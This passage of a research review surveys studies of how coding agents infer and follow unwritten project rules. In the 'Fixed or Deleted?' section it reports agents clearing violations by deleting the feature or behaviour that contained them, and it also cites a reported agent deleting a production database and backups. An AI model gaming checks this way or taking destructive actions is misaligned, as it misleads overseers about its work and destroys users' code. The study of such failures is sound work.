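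Some of the maintainers' standards are grade one, because surrounding code and contribution guides show them. The 32% rejection rate for human patches suggests that others are known only to a particular reviewer. No agent could meet those without asking, and human contributors sometimes fail to meet them too.

METR does not take its result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The review therefore measures how much unwritten knowledge was missing from a first draft, before any reviewer feedback.

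### Requirements that the task leaves out

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studied task requirements that the task's description omits. One of its 163 tasks concerns OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. A user reported that importing a file with tab-separated values (TSV) removed spaces at the start and end of each value, even with the trimming option switched off. The report did not mention files with comma-separated values (CSV), which OpenRefine imports with the same component. The unstated requirement was to leave CSV importing unchanged. A patch that changed how both formats are imported would fix the reported problem but alter the data of CSV users.

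Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract such requirements from each issue, the repository and the developers' eventual solution, and two of the researchers reviewed every requirement. Each task has 4.5 of them on average. Most are grade one because the researchers required evidence in the repository for each.

The agents were Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each run with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. On average they solved 31.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol then classified each failed run, from its record, by the earliest stage at which it went wrong. Missed requirements were the most common cause and accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the agent and model. Faulty plans accounted for 5.5% to 17.8% and faulty code for 7.4% to 37.4%. In a sample of 50 failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications matched people's in 46.

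Each failure is assigned to the earliest stage that went wrong, so an agent that missed a requirement and also wrote faulty code counts only as having missed the requirement. This raises the share of failures attributed to requirements. Zhou and colleagues also derived the requirements partly from the developers' own solution, so some could be choices that another acceptable solution would make differently. Their finding that requirements are a major bottleneck is plausible, but the exact share is uncertain.

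*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) gave agents 100 repositories containing 4,068 known bugs in total, with no task description beyond an instruction to find and fix as many bugs as possible. A repair counted if it passed hidden tests from the project's own fix for that bug. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3%.

These rates reflect the difficulty of searching large repositories more than the difficulty of inferring rules. People had missed the same bugs for a long time. The faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the developers' fix came a median of 293 days later. An agent that is about to edit one function has much less code to examine. Lieret and colleagues came closer to that situation by giving two models more information in a further experiment with 684 of the bugs.

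| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| The names of the files that the fixes changed | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| The lines that the fixes changed | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Those lines, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| The text of the bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| The lines and the bug reports, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

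In the fourth condition, the agent knew exactly where the bug was but not what the code should do. Sol repaired 39% of the bugs, and 87% when it also had the bug report, which describes the faulty behaviour. Once the bug had been located, most of the difficulty was therefore in working out the expected behaviour. An agent preparing an ordinary edit is worse off than Sol was here, because nobody has told it that its change could break a rule.

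Some of these expectations were written down. Lieret and colleagues kept only bugs that an agent could recognise from the repository alone, using types, documentation and existing tests as well as the surrounding code. The rules were thus either written or grade one. They had three language models judge each candidate and dropped the 40% for which the models did not all agree that the repository revealed the expected behaviour. For as many as 40% of the candidates, then, the expected behaviour may be discoverable only by running the program or asking its developers. Four people audited 50 of the remaining bugs and mostly agreed that they were discoverable.

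Hidden tests don't depend on a model's opinion, but they are also biased. OpenAI has warned that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change. Lieret and colleagues filtered out tests that were too specific, and the 87% in the last condition shows that most of the remaining tests were fair.

### Rules lost in a rewrite

In a rewrite, the agent has to preserve everything the old code did for its users, including what nobody thought to mention. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, translate twelve features of a business system for shopping malls from Visual Basic 6 into C#. A company had run the system for over twenty years in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft has discontinued. For each feature, the agent received the complete old code and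 worked in a single session without human help.

Alves, who maintains the old system, listed its 160 business rules and 171 database operations beforehand, then checked which ones the new code preserved. An engineer who had not taken part judged the 160 rules independently and agreed with Alves on 149.

| Complexity of the feature | Rules preserved | Database operations preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low (6 features) | 83% | 100% |
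| Medium (4 features) | 85% | 77% |
| High (2 features) | 42% | 51% |

Overall, the agent preserved 70% of the 331 items. Of the 100 it failed to preserve, it had left out 94 and implemented only 6 incorrectly. In the feature that records when a mobile device last synchronised, for example, the old code checked whether a record already existed. If so, it updated the record, and otherwise it inserted a new one. The agent's version always inserted:

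```python
# old behaviour
if record_exists(device):
    update_record(device)
else:
    insert_record(device)

# new behaviour
insert_record(device)
```

The new code therefore created duplicates, breaking the unwritten invariant that synchronising again does not add a second record. The agent had apparently identified the intended behaviour, because it named its function `UpsertDeviceSyncAsync` ("upsert" means "update or insert"), but it still omitted the check.

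The agent mostly preserved explicit rules, such as a validation in its own function, but often lost rules that were implicit in other code. One was the condition `IdMarca > 0`, which excludes invalid records from the query that loads the list of brands. Another was the parameter `NaoEnergia`, which excludes electricity from a list when it is switched on. A third rule protects certain codes from deletion, and the program loads one of the values it depends on from the database at start-up. Someone reading the source code can see that this protection exists but not which code it protects, so the rule is partly grade two. The other two are grade one.

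A rule's location mattered more than the size of the feature. The agent preserved 92% of the rules in a 4,158-line feature, where most rules were in well-organised classes, but only 67% in the 926-line brands feature. The rules it missed tended to be in form event handlers, such as those for clicks. An agent looking for invariants before an edit should therefore read the callers and the interface code as well as the main class.

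Alves and colleagues illustrate the difference between explicit and implicit rules with examples but do not give a rate for each. They studied only two complex features in one company's system, and had the agent make a single attempt. They expect that human feedback would have improved the results.

### When the agent cannot see the old code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether lost rules cause trouble later. They removed the code inside selected functions in real projects, leaving the names and parameters, and had an agent rewrite it. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour. This gave them two copies of each project that passed the same tests, one with the original human code and one with the agent's. The same model then attempted the project's next real task on each copy.

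The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, and the tasks came from four benchmarks. The models did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In 454 cases, a model solved the task on only one of the two copies, and in 64% of these it solved the one with human code. If authorship made no difference, the split should be about even.

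Patel and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the cases in which only the human copy worked. The length and complexity of the rewritten functions did not. The clearest signal in the rewritten code was a change in which inputs a function accepts or how it handles errors. Suppose the human version reads a setting directly, so a missing setting raises an error, while the agent's version uses a default:

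```python
timeout = config.timeout                   # human: fails if it is missing
timeout = getattr(config, "timeout", None)  # agent: carries on with None
```

Tests that always supply the setting pass on both versions. Code added later may rely on the error or fail when it receives `None`.

When the agent had changed this kind of contract, the odds that only the human copy worked were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). DeepSeek V4 Pro judged which versions contained such a change. With Kimi K2.6 as the judge, the ratio was 1.70. These changes explain only a small part of the overall difference. A model that examined individual failures traced the failing test to the changed contract in 20.6% of cases. In 85.9%, the second edit had left the changed contract in place. A longer series of edits could therefore accumulate such changes, but Patel and colleagues tested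 only two steps.

The agent could not see the original function, so it had to infer the contract from callers, documentation and tests, and it could not recover any part they didn't reflect. An agent that edits existing code has more information, as Claude Code did in the shopping-mall system. The experiment is still the clearest evidence that losing an unwritten condition causes problems after the tests have passed, because the two copies differed only in who had written the functions.

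### Editing without reading the dependencies

An agent that hasn't opened a file can follow the rules in it only by luck. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked which files agents read before they acted. They built about 7,400 tasks from 115 Python repositories for which they knew what other code each function uses. They tested OpenHands, smolagents and Agno, each with three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B), and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash judged from the log of each run whether the agent had read the right files, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

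| Task | Wrong set of files read, Claude Code | Range over all ten combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Write a missing function | 23% | 22% to 33% |
| Delete, add or move code and files | 19% | 19% to 68% |
| Run or test a function | 74% | 51% to 99% |

The measure is seriously flawed because it also counts a run as wrong if the agent read files it did not need. Do and colleagues report that the agents they inspected by hand tended to act too early. Some moved a function to another file without opening the files that referred to it, and others deleted the wrong file because they had not checked which files imported which. But the percentages do not separate these mistakes from harmless extra reading. They also measure what the agents read, not whether they broke rules, and the information the agents skipped was grade one.

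GPT-5 running in OpenHands also changed the function's description in 59% of tasks that required it only to write the missing code. That description is often the only record of a rule, so a careless rewording can turn a grade-one condition into one that only the maintainers know.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, telling OpenHands to inspect the relevant files first lowered its rate of reading errors only from 60% to 56%. Giving it both guidelines chosen for each task and a set of tools, including ones that trace dependencies, lowered the rate to 44%. For smolagents, the rate fell from 52% to 39% with the instructions and to 21% with the tools and guidelines.

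An agent can read the right file without noticing the rule in it. In *SWE-sweep*, after 140 actions, GPT-5.6 Sol had opened 18.5% of the files with known bugs but had fully repaired only 1.7% of them.

Incident reports could show the harm agents cause by breaking unwritten rules, but only if they identify the assumption the agent broke. Do and colleagues cite a press report that an agent deleted a start-up's production database and its backups, but they do not say which assumption failed, so the case is not evidence about unwritten rules in particular.

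### Models that nobody has tested this way

Most of this evidence comes from older models. METR, Yu and colleagues, and Do and colleagues tested no model newer than Gemini 3 Pro. Patel and colleagues' newest model was MiniMax M2.5, and Alves and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6. The most recent results come from *SWE-RPG*, which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and *SWE-sweep*, which tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these studies included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which Sun and colleagues used in their work on copied mistakes.

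Newer models probably break fewer unwritten rules, but some evidence suggests that their compliance improves more slowly than their test results. SWE-Shield ran four models in the same agent software on the same issues. The best model passed the tests 43% of the time and the worst 13%, but the share of their patches that met every applicable constraint differed less, at 50% and about 40%. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. It considers this trend weak because it largely disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model at each date.

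Repeating METR's review with current models on the same issues would not settle how often agents break unwritten rules. A model that saw a project's accepted fix during training could reproduce the maintainers' unwritten preferences without inferring them. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and is building replacements that it describes as uncontaminated. A fair test needs issues that the projects resolved after the model's training ended, and maintainers willing to review the patches.

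## Do agents follow the rules once they are told them?

An agent that breaks a rule may not have known it, or may have known it and still not complied. Recovering a project's unwritten rules helps only with the first problem. The patch looks the same in both cases, so counting violations alone does not distinguish them.

To test whether an agent breaks a rule because it doesn't know it, researchers can give the agent the same task twice, once with the rule in its instructions and once without, and run the same hidden tests on both patches. Violations that disappear when the agent sees the rule were probably due to ignorance. If the agent still breaks the rule, it may have overlooked or misunderstood it, or tried to follow it and failed.

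### The same repair with and without the rule

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran this experiment on 303 tasks in 75 open-source Python projects. (These are not the He and colleagues who built RepoNorm.) The rules come from code reviews. For example, a contributor to Pydantic, a data validation library, added a feature by changing a public format. A reviewer asked for an extra parameter instead, so that code written for the old format would keep working.

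A language model turned such requests into general rules and looked for code in other projects where the same rule made sense. It then built a repair task around each rule, using three patches. The mutant patch puts a bug into working code. The non-compliant patch fixes the bug but breaks the rule, and the gold patch fixes the bug and follows the rule. Each task also has a functional test for the bug and a constraint test for the rule. He, Wang and colleagues kept a task only if the tests gave these results:

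| Version of the project | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | not needed |
| With the mutant patch | fails | not needed |
| Mutant, then non-compliant patch | passes | fails |
| Mutant, then gold patch | passes | passes |

The third row shows that an agent can fix the bug without following the rule, and the fourth that it can do both.

One task concerns a function that saves a table as a file for the statistics program Stata. The original code raises an error if a column has a type that the function does not support. The mutant patch removes the error, so the function silently accepts the column. The bug report asks for an explicit error, and the rule requires the error message to name the unsupported type. In simplified form, the two repairs differ like this:

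```python
# non-compliant repair
raise NotImplementedError("Unsupported data type")

# gold repair
raise NotImplementedError(f"Unsupported data type: {dtype}")
```

The functional test checks that saving a column of complex numbers raises an error. The constraint test also checks that the error message contains `complex128`, the name of that type.

Four models attempted every task in the same agent software. Each cell below gives the number of repairs that passed the functional tests, then the share of those that broke the rule.

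| Model | Rule left out | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229, 45% | 227, 30% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217, 49% | 187, 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212, 46% | 202, 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48, 79% | 28, 54% |
| All four | 706, 49% | 644, 34% |

In SWE-Gate, agents that were told the rule still broke it in 221 of 644 working repairs. Stating the rule lowered the violation rate by 15 percentage points, from 49% to 34%, so not knowing the rule explains less than a third of the violations. In SWE-Shield, by Yu and colleagues, giving agents the constraints lowered violations by at most 6.35 points. SWE-Gate's executable tests are probably more accurate than SWE-Shield's language-model judges.

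The agents fixed fewer bugs when they were told the rule. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that a second requirement makes the repair harder and may steer an agent away from a simpler patch that would have worked. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so chance may explain some of the difference. The violation rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the study included only tasks where a natural repair breaks the rule.

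The three stronger models complied in 75% to 80% of working repairs when the rule was to preserve an order or the arguments of a call, but in only 46% to 63% when the rule required the repair to cover more than the reported case. The Tiktoken omission was a failure to follow the second kind of rule.

### Rules in instruction files

Developers usually tell agents a project's rules in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

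Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 tasks from popular projects without one. On average, the developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4%. Files generated by a language model lowered it by 2% on the first set and 0.5% on the second. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

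The agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But a task's tests check whether the new code works, and choosing the right package tool rarely affects that. The study therefore shows that instruction files don't make agents much better at solving tasks, but the files may still protect conditions that the tests don't cover. RepoNorm similarly found clear gains on contribution norms but no significant gains on functional tests.

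Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect on correctness with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The experiment had only 17 tasks, so it would often have missed even a 30-point effect. Khatri examined the patches that came closest to passing and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one task, a library had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but the agent could also have missed an unstated requirement, if nothing in the task ruled out retrying.

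One instruction file in Khatri's study did change how an agent worked. It warned that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt with the file and 3.7 times without it. The difference comes from only a few tasks, but it fits the idea that a specific fact helps an agent more than a general overview. Gloaguen and colleagues found that repository overviews did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

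### A rule that nobody could guess

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, isolated compliance by adding an arbitrary rule to the end of each instruction file. The agent had to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. No agent could infer this rule from the code, but the file stated it, so ignorance cannot explain a violation unless the agent software failed to deliver the file. They tried four wordings of the rule on 86 tasks, three times each. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which every affected function had the comment.

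| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment") | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify") | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify … without") | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The best result was 78%, for a one-line rule that takes seconds to follow. The two open models almost always ignored it, which may be partly because they ran in different agent software from the Claude models. These rates look inconsistent with the obedience that Gloaguen and colleagues observed. The difference is probably that an agent has to install packages anyway, so an instruction to use `uv` only changes how it does so, whereas a marker comment is an extra step that the task doesn't need. Many invariants are like the marker comment,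 because the feature appears to work without them.

In all three combinations where wording made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional version of the rule less often than either direct version. This matters for inferred rules because many of them, like RepoNorm's norms, apply only under some condition. Tsuchida and colleagues think conditional rules are easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition. They tested only one sentence per style, so the results may also depend on the particular sentences they used.

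Compliance is similarly uneven in real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned the explicit instructions in 621 versions of instruction files into scripts and ran them on 6,541 commits written by agents. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never, so an average compliance rate is a poor guide to whether they will follow a particular rule. Developers may not notice when an agent breaks a rule, because, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out, nothing built into an instruction file confirms that an agent has followed it.

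### More rules, less working code

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) examined how agents perform as stated requirements accumulate. Agents built the same 19-operation web service from scratch in eight web frameworks. In the easiest version, the prompt specified only the framework. Harder versions added up to three requirements: a layered architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (a library that lets a program handle database rows as objects). The study used 291 checks to test the service's responses and separate programs to inspect the code for each structural requirement.

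For the eight combinations of agent and model that did reasonably well on the easiest version, the share of passed checks was on average 30 percentage points lower on the hardest version. The agents mostly built what the prompt described, but their services worked less well. Broken structural requirements explain little of the drop, because removing the penalty that gave those services a score of zero changed no result by more than 2.7 points. SWE-Gate's agents also fixed fewer bugs when they had a rule to follow.

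The number of rules may not be the cause. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the share of passed checks by 19 points on average and requiring the layered architecture lowered it by 9, while requiring the mapper made almost no difference. A service with a real database is harder to write, and wrong queries and database errors were leading causes of failure. The structural checks were also lenient, since a program that imported the mapper and then bypassed it would have passed them.

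Dente and colleagues also removed features from existing projects and asked agents to restore them. The agents had to infer the conventions from the remaining code, so this test comes closer to the problem of unwritten rules. GPT-5.2 did best, restoring the whole service in 55% of its attempts with the better of two agent programs. Dente and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the conventions.

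### Findings from a checker

An agent given a rule in an instruction file has to work out where it applies, whereas a checker can report that a particular line breaks a particular rule. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how much such reports help, using CodeAssure, a commercial checker sold by Wynter's employer, CodeAssure Labs. The team that built the checker also wrote the program that scored the repairs, although the scoring did not use the checker.

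Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests (proposed changes) to ten open-source projects and left five other pull requests correct. Claude Code then worked on each pull request with three models. In five runs per model, it was told only to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In another five, it received the checker's findings, each with a location and a goal for the repair but no patch. If violations remained, it got a second session.

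The table shows how many runs repaired every defect in the pull request. A run did not count if it deleted a file that the pull request had added.

| Model | Visible in the code | Project convention | Architecture rule | Several defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 15 of 15 | 11 of 40 | 5 of 45 | 4 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 alone | 15 of 15 | 20 of 40 | 19 of 45 | 5 of 25 |
| Fable 5.1 alone | 14 of 15 | 21 of 40 | 13 of 45 | 8 of 25 |
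| Haiku 4.5 with findings | 11 of 15 | 38 of 40 | 35 of 45 | 23 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with findings | 15 of 15 | 40 of 40 | 41 of 45 | 22 of 25 |
| Fable 5.1 with findings | 15 of 15 | 40 of 40 | 45 of 45 | 25 of 25 |

A defect visible in the code might be a renamed function whose callers still use the old name. One architecture rule bars modules that handle data from importing modules that handle web requests, and another requires a test for every new command. Working alone, the agents fixed nearly every visible defect but fixed the architecture violation in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. Those 45 runs cover nine pull requests, so they are not 45 separate violations.

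Wynter later built the repaired versions and checked that they kept the new feature. By this stricter measure, Haiku's repair rate rose from 26% to 69% with the findings, Sonnet's from 46% to 90%, and Fable's from 45% to 93%. Sonnet with the findings repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone, and cost $0.17 per change compared with Fable's $0.91.

The main obstacle here was therefore finding the violations. Once the agents knew where they were, even the smallest model repaired most of them. SWE-Gate's agents often broke rules they had been told, but they received the rule as a sentence before they began, while Wynter's received a report of an existing violation with its exact location. The models and rules also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the form of the message matters.

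Wynter's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checker's findings either. The two workflows had different instructions, and only the one with the checker could have a second session. Four of the ten projects also had instruction files, some of which described rules that the planted defects broke, so the agents without the checker sometimes knew the rule.

The checker found all 31 defects because Wynter had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the defects broke. Nine free code-analysis tools without those rules found 8 of the defects between them. GitHub Copilot's automatic code review, also without custom rules, did not significantly improve the repair rate. The experiment shows the benefit of telling an agent about a violation once somebody has recovered the rule, but it does not test the recovery itself.

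### Clearing a finding by deleting the feature

An agent can also remove a violation by deleting the code that contains it. If a new module imports something it should not, deleting the module removes both the forbidden import and the feature. Working alone, Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. If success had meant only that the defect was gone, Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45%.

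CodeAssure therefore also reports deleted files as findings. With that check, deletions fell to 0 for Fable, 2 for Sonnet and 7 for Haiku. When Wynter switched it off and left the other findings on, deletions rose to 17, 29 and 19. An agent thus needs to know what it must preserve as well as which rule it has broken.

The check covers only whole files. In 21 of the repairs Wynter examined, the agent kept a Python file but removed the behaviour that the pull request had added to it. One such repair deleted a validator, a function that rejects bad data, because its import broke a layering rule. The repaired code obeyed the layering rule but no longer enforced a condition on the data.

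Agents working alone also changed code that needed no repair. On the five correct pull requests, they edited the code in 16 of 25 runs for Haiku, all 25 for Sonnet and 20 for Fable, which deleted the feature in its other five runs. With the checker, which had nothing to report, no agent edited anything. The instructions may explain the difference, since the agents working alone had to fix any problems they could find, while those with the checker had an empty list.

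An incomplete list of errors can make an agent less careful. One pull request added a required parameter to a function and left four old calls without it. The checker reported one of the four. In four of its five runs, Haiku corrected only that call, although it had repaired all four every time it worked without the checker. Sonnet and Fable gave the parameter a default value, which fixed every call. An inferred rule that covers only some of the affected code could mislead a weaker model in the same way.

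### Turning an instruction file into checks

Someone has to write the rules that a checker enforces. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, built a tool that derives them from an existing instruction file. ContextCov splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" does not become a rule for the whole project. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and chooses a suitable type of check. Another model writes the check, which the developers can read and edit. Sharma illustrates the types with the instruction file of Microsoft's code editor VS Code:

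| Rule in the file | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|
| Never use `npm run compile` | A stand-in for the `npm` program refuses the command |
| Leave out unnecessary parentheses around a parameter | A search of the code's syntax |
| Files in `workbench` belong in one of four subfolders | A test of each file's location |
| Do not use another component's storage keys | A language model reads the change and gives a warning |

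Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 repair tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The tasks predate instruction files, so a language model wrote one for each project from its documentation and settings. With ContextCov, 88.3% of the final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the file. When another language model reviewed the patch against the file and gave the agent its comments, 50.3% had no violations, fewer than with no review.

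The 88.3% partly reflects the experiment's setup, because ContextCov's own checks decided what counted as a violation and also gave the agent up to five rounds of feedback. The benchmark's own tests are better evidence. Agents solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% with the file alone, a small but statistically significant difference. Enforcing the rules did not make agents write working code less often, whereas telling agents the rules did in SWE-Gate.

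The checks also produce false alarms. Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code and had people inspect 384 of the reported violations, of which about 83% were correct. Some false alarms occur because ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it enforces "Use pnpm" by blocking three other package managers everywhere, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm by making the rule more precise, whereas a missed violation goes unnoticed.

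### What this means for an inferred invariant

An inferred invariant will probably help an agent most if it is presented as a specific finding the agent can check. With only a rule such as "text with surrogates must not cause an error", the agent must remember it and notice every code path it covers. A property-based test can supply a concrete counterexample, such as a text that Tiktoken encodes normally but rejects when the user asks for windows. The agent can run that input before and after its repair. It should also receive the general rule, or it may fix only the reported input, as Haiku fixed only the reported call.

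None of these experiments tested that combination. Wynter's findings concerned the structure of code, and ContextCov's checks cover commands, code patterns and the arrangement of files, so neither shows how agents respond to counterexamples to conditions on run-time values. A wrong finding could also do more harm than a vague rule. Xu and Wu's agents usually followed outdated instruction files rather than the existing code, so an agent told to fix a violation of a false invariant may change correct code to satisfy it.

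## How could a project require invariants to be inferred before a change?

A project could make the search for unwritten invariants part of a gate, a check that a change must pass before the project merges it. The methods described so far suggest a gate with six steps:

1. Find what the change can affect: the functions the agent plans to edit, the code that calls them, and the code that relies on the same data.
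2. Gather candidate invariants for that code from its text, its history and its recorded runs.
3. Attach evidence to each candidate, both for and against it.
4. Put the unresolved candidates to an owner, someone with the authority to decide what the project promises.
5. Turn the other candidates into executable checks, such as property-based tests.
6. Make the edit, run the checks, and compare the old and new code on the same inputs.

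The first five steps come before the edit because an agent that has already changed the code may infer conditions from its own version. Agents also tend to discard earlier knowledge. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), language models regenerated a program's tests after an edit that left its behaviour unchanged. On average, the models dropped 10.9 existing tests and wrote 11.8 new ones, which covered less of the code.

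No study appears to have tested the whole sequence. Researchers have tested several parts of it, mostly on changes that somebody had already made.

### The Tiktoken change at the gate

In the Tiktoken task, an agent added an option to encode text in windows but left the surrogate repair out of the new code. The six steps could have gone like this.

1. The agent plans to edit `encode`, which passes text to the Rust encoder, so it lists every function that calls that encoder.
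2. Two of the functions on the list repair surrogates, so it proposes the rule "any text that reaches the Rust encoder has had its surrogates repaired".
3. Those two functions, a comment and the changelog support the rule. But two other functions on the list contradict it, so the agent narrows the rule to `encode`, with or without windows. He and colleagues record where they found the evidence for a rule separately from the code that the rule governs. That separation is useful here, because all the evidence is in old code and the rule has to govern a new branch.
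4. The agent asks a maintainer: "`encode` accepts text with broken emoji. Should it still accept such text when the user asks for windows?" The maintainer can answer in one word.
5. The agent writes the property-based test below, slightly simplified.
6. The agent adds the option, runs the test, and compares the old and new versions of `encode` on ordinary calls.

```python
def repair(text):
    return text.encode("utf-16", "surrogatepass").decode("utf-16", "replace")

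any_text = st.text(st.characters() | st.characters(categories=["Cs"]))

@given(text=any_text, size=st.integers(1, 20))
def test_windows_repair_surrogates(text, size):
    result = enc.encode(text, chunk_size=size, chunk_overlap=0)
    assert result == enc.encode(repair(text), chunk_size=size, chunk_overlap=0)
```

`Cs` is Unicode's label for surrogates. They make up only 2,048 of about 1.1 million code points, so the generator has to target them specifically. The agent's actual patch would fail this test because the first call to `encode` raises an error. A patch that repaired each window separately would fail too, because a window size of 1 splits every surrogate pair.

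The comparison in step 6 would miss the fault because the agent left the old path unchanged and the fault is in a new branch. Only the inferred rule can reveal it. However, this example relies on hindsight. An agent that didn't know about the fault would have to include this rule among its candidates and choose a generator that produces surrogates.

### Finding what a change can affect

An edit to one function can break another that nobody touched. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in overthere, a Java library for running commands on other computers. One function escaped special characters so that the command line would treat them as ordinary text. Another identified the characters that callers still had to escape themselves. A developer extended the first function to escape `%` as well, but the second still identified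 `%` as a character to escape, so callers escaped it again and the output was wrong.

The unwritten invariant was that exactly one side handles each character. Each function looked correct on its own, so an agent would have had to read the callers of the edited function and notice what else they relied on.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, tested a simpler form of this step. Their tool maps which tests exercise which code and lists the tests the agent should run for its change. With the tool, 1.82% of previously passing tests failed after the agents' changes, compared with 6.08% without it. Telling agents to write tests first, without pointing them to the relevant ones, raised the figure to 9.94%. The experiment used two small open models, on 100 and 25 tasks. It measured only broken tests, so it shows that a dependency map helps agents protect written conditions. The same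 map could guide a search for unwritten ones, but nobody has measured that.

### Judging patches by their invariants

*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) used Daikon's likely invariants to judge patches that automatic repair tools wrote for Java programs. The patches passed the available tests, but 109 of the 139 in the main experiment were wrong.

Invalidator runs Daikon on the faulty program, on the version that the developers fixed, and on the version with the tool's patch. It rejects the patch in either of two cases:

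- A condition held in both the faulty and the fixed version during passing tests, but Daikon no longer reports it for the patched version. The patch has probably damaged behaviour that worked.
- A condition held in the faulty version but not the fixed one during failing tests, and Daikon still reports it for the patched version. The bug is probably still there.

In one example, an optimisation routine could loop forever. A repair tool made it return after a single round, which satisfied the tests. Daikon had reported that the counter of rounds goes up during each call to the original code, but for the patched code it reported that the counter goes up by exactly one. Invalidator rejected the patch because the old condition was missing from the patched code's list. An assertion that the counter goes up would still have passed, so comparing the two lists revealed more than checking the old conditions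 again would have.

With invariants alone, Invalidator caught 56 of the 109 wrong patches and wrongly rejected 2 of the 30 correct ones. A cruder rule, which rejects any patch whose invariants differ from those of the developers' fix, caught 59 wrong patches but also rejected 7 correct ones. Invalidator caught 51% of the wrong patches when it used every method that the tests ran, but 35% when it used only the methods that the developers had changed.

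Invalidator needs the developers' correct version, which doesn't exist when an agent is about to make an ordinary change. For bugs introduced by an edit, the Invalidator paper suggests that the version before the edit could be used instead. A gate would also use the earlier version, but then it could not tell which differences the edit was supposed to make.

### Taking the intended differences from the patch's description

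*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that infers the intended differences from a pull request's title, description, discussion and linked issues. The tool uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, to write a program that contains the old and new versions of the changed function, along with assertions about which behaviour should stay the same, which should change, and which is new.

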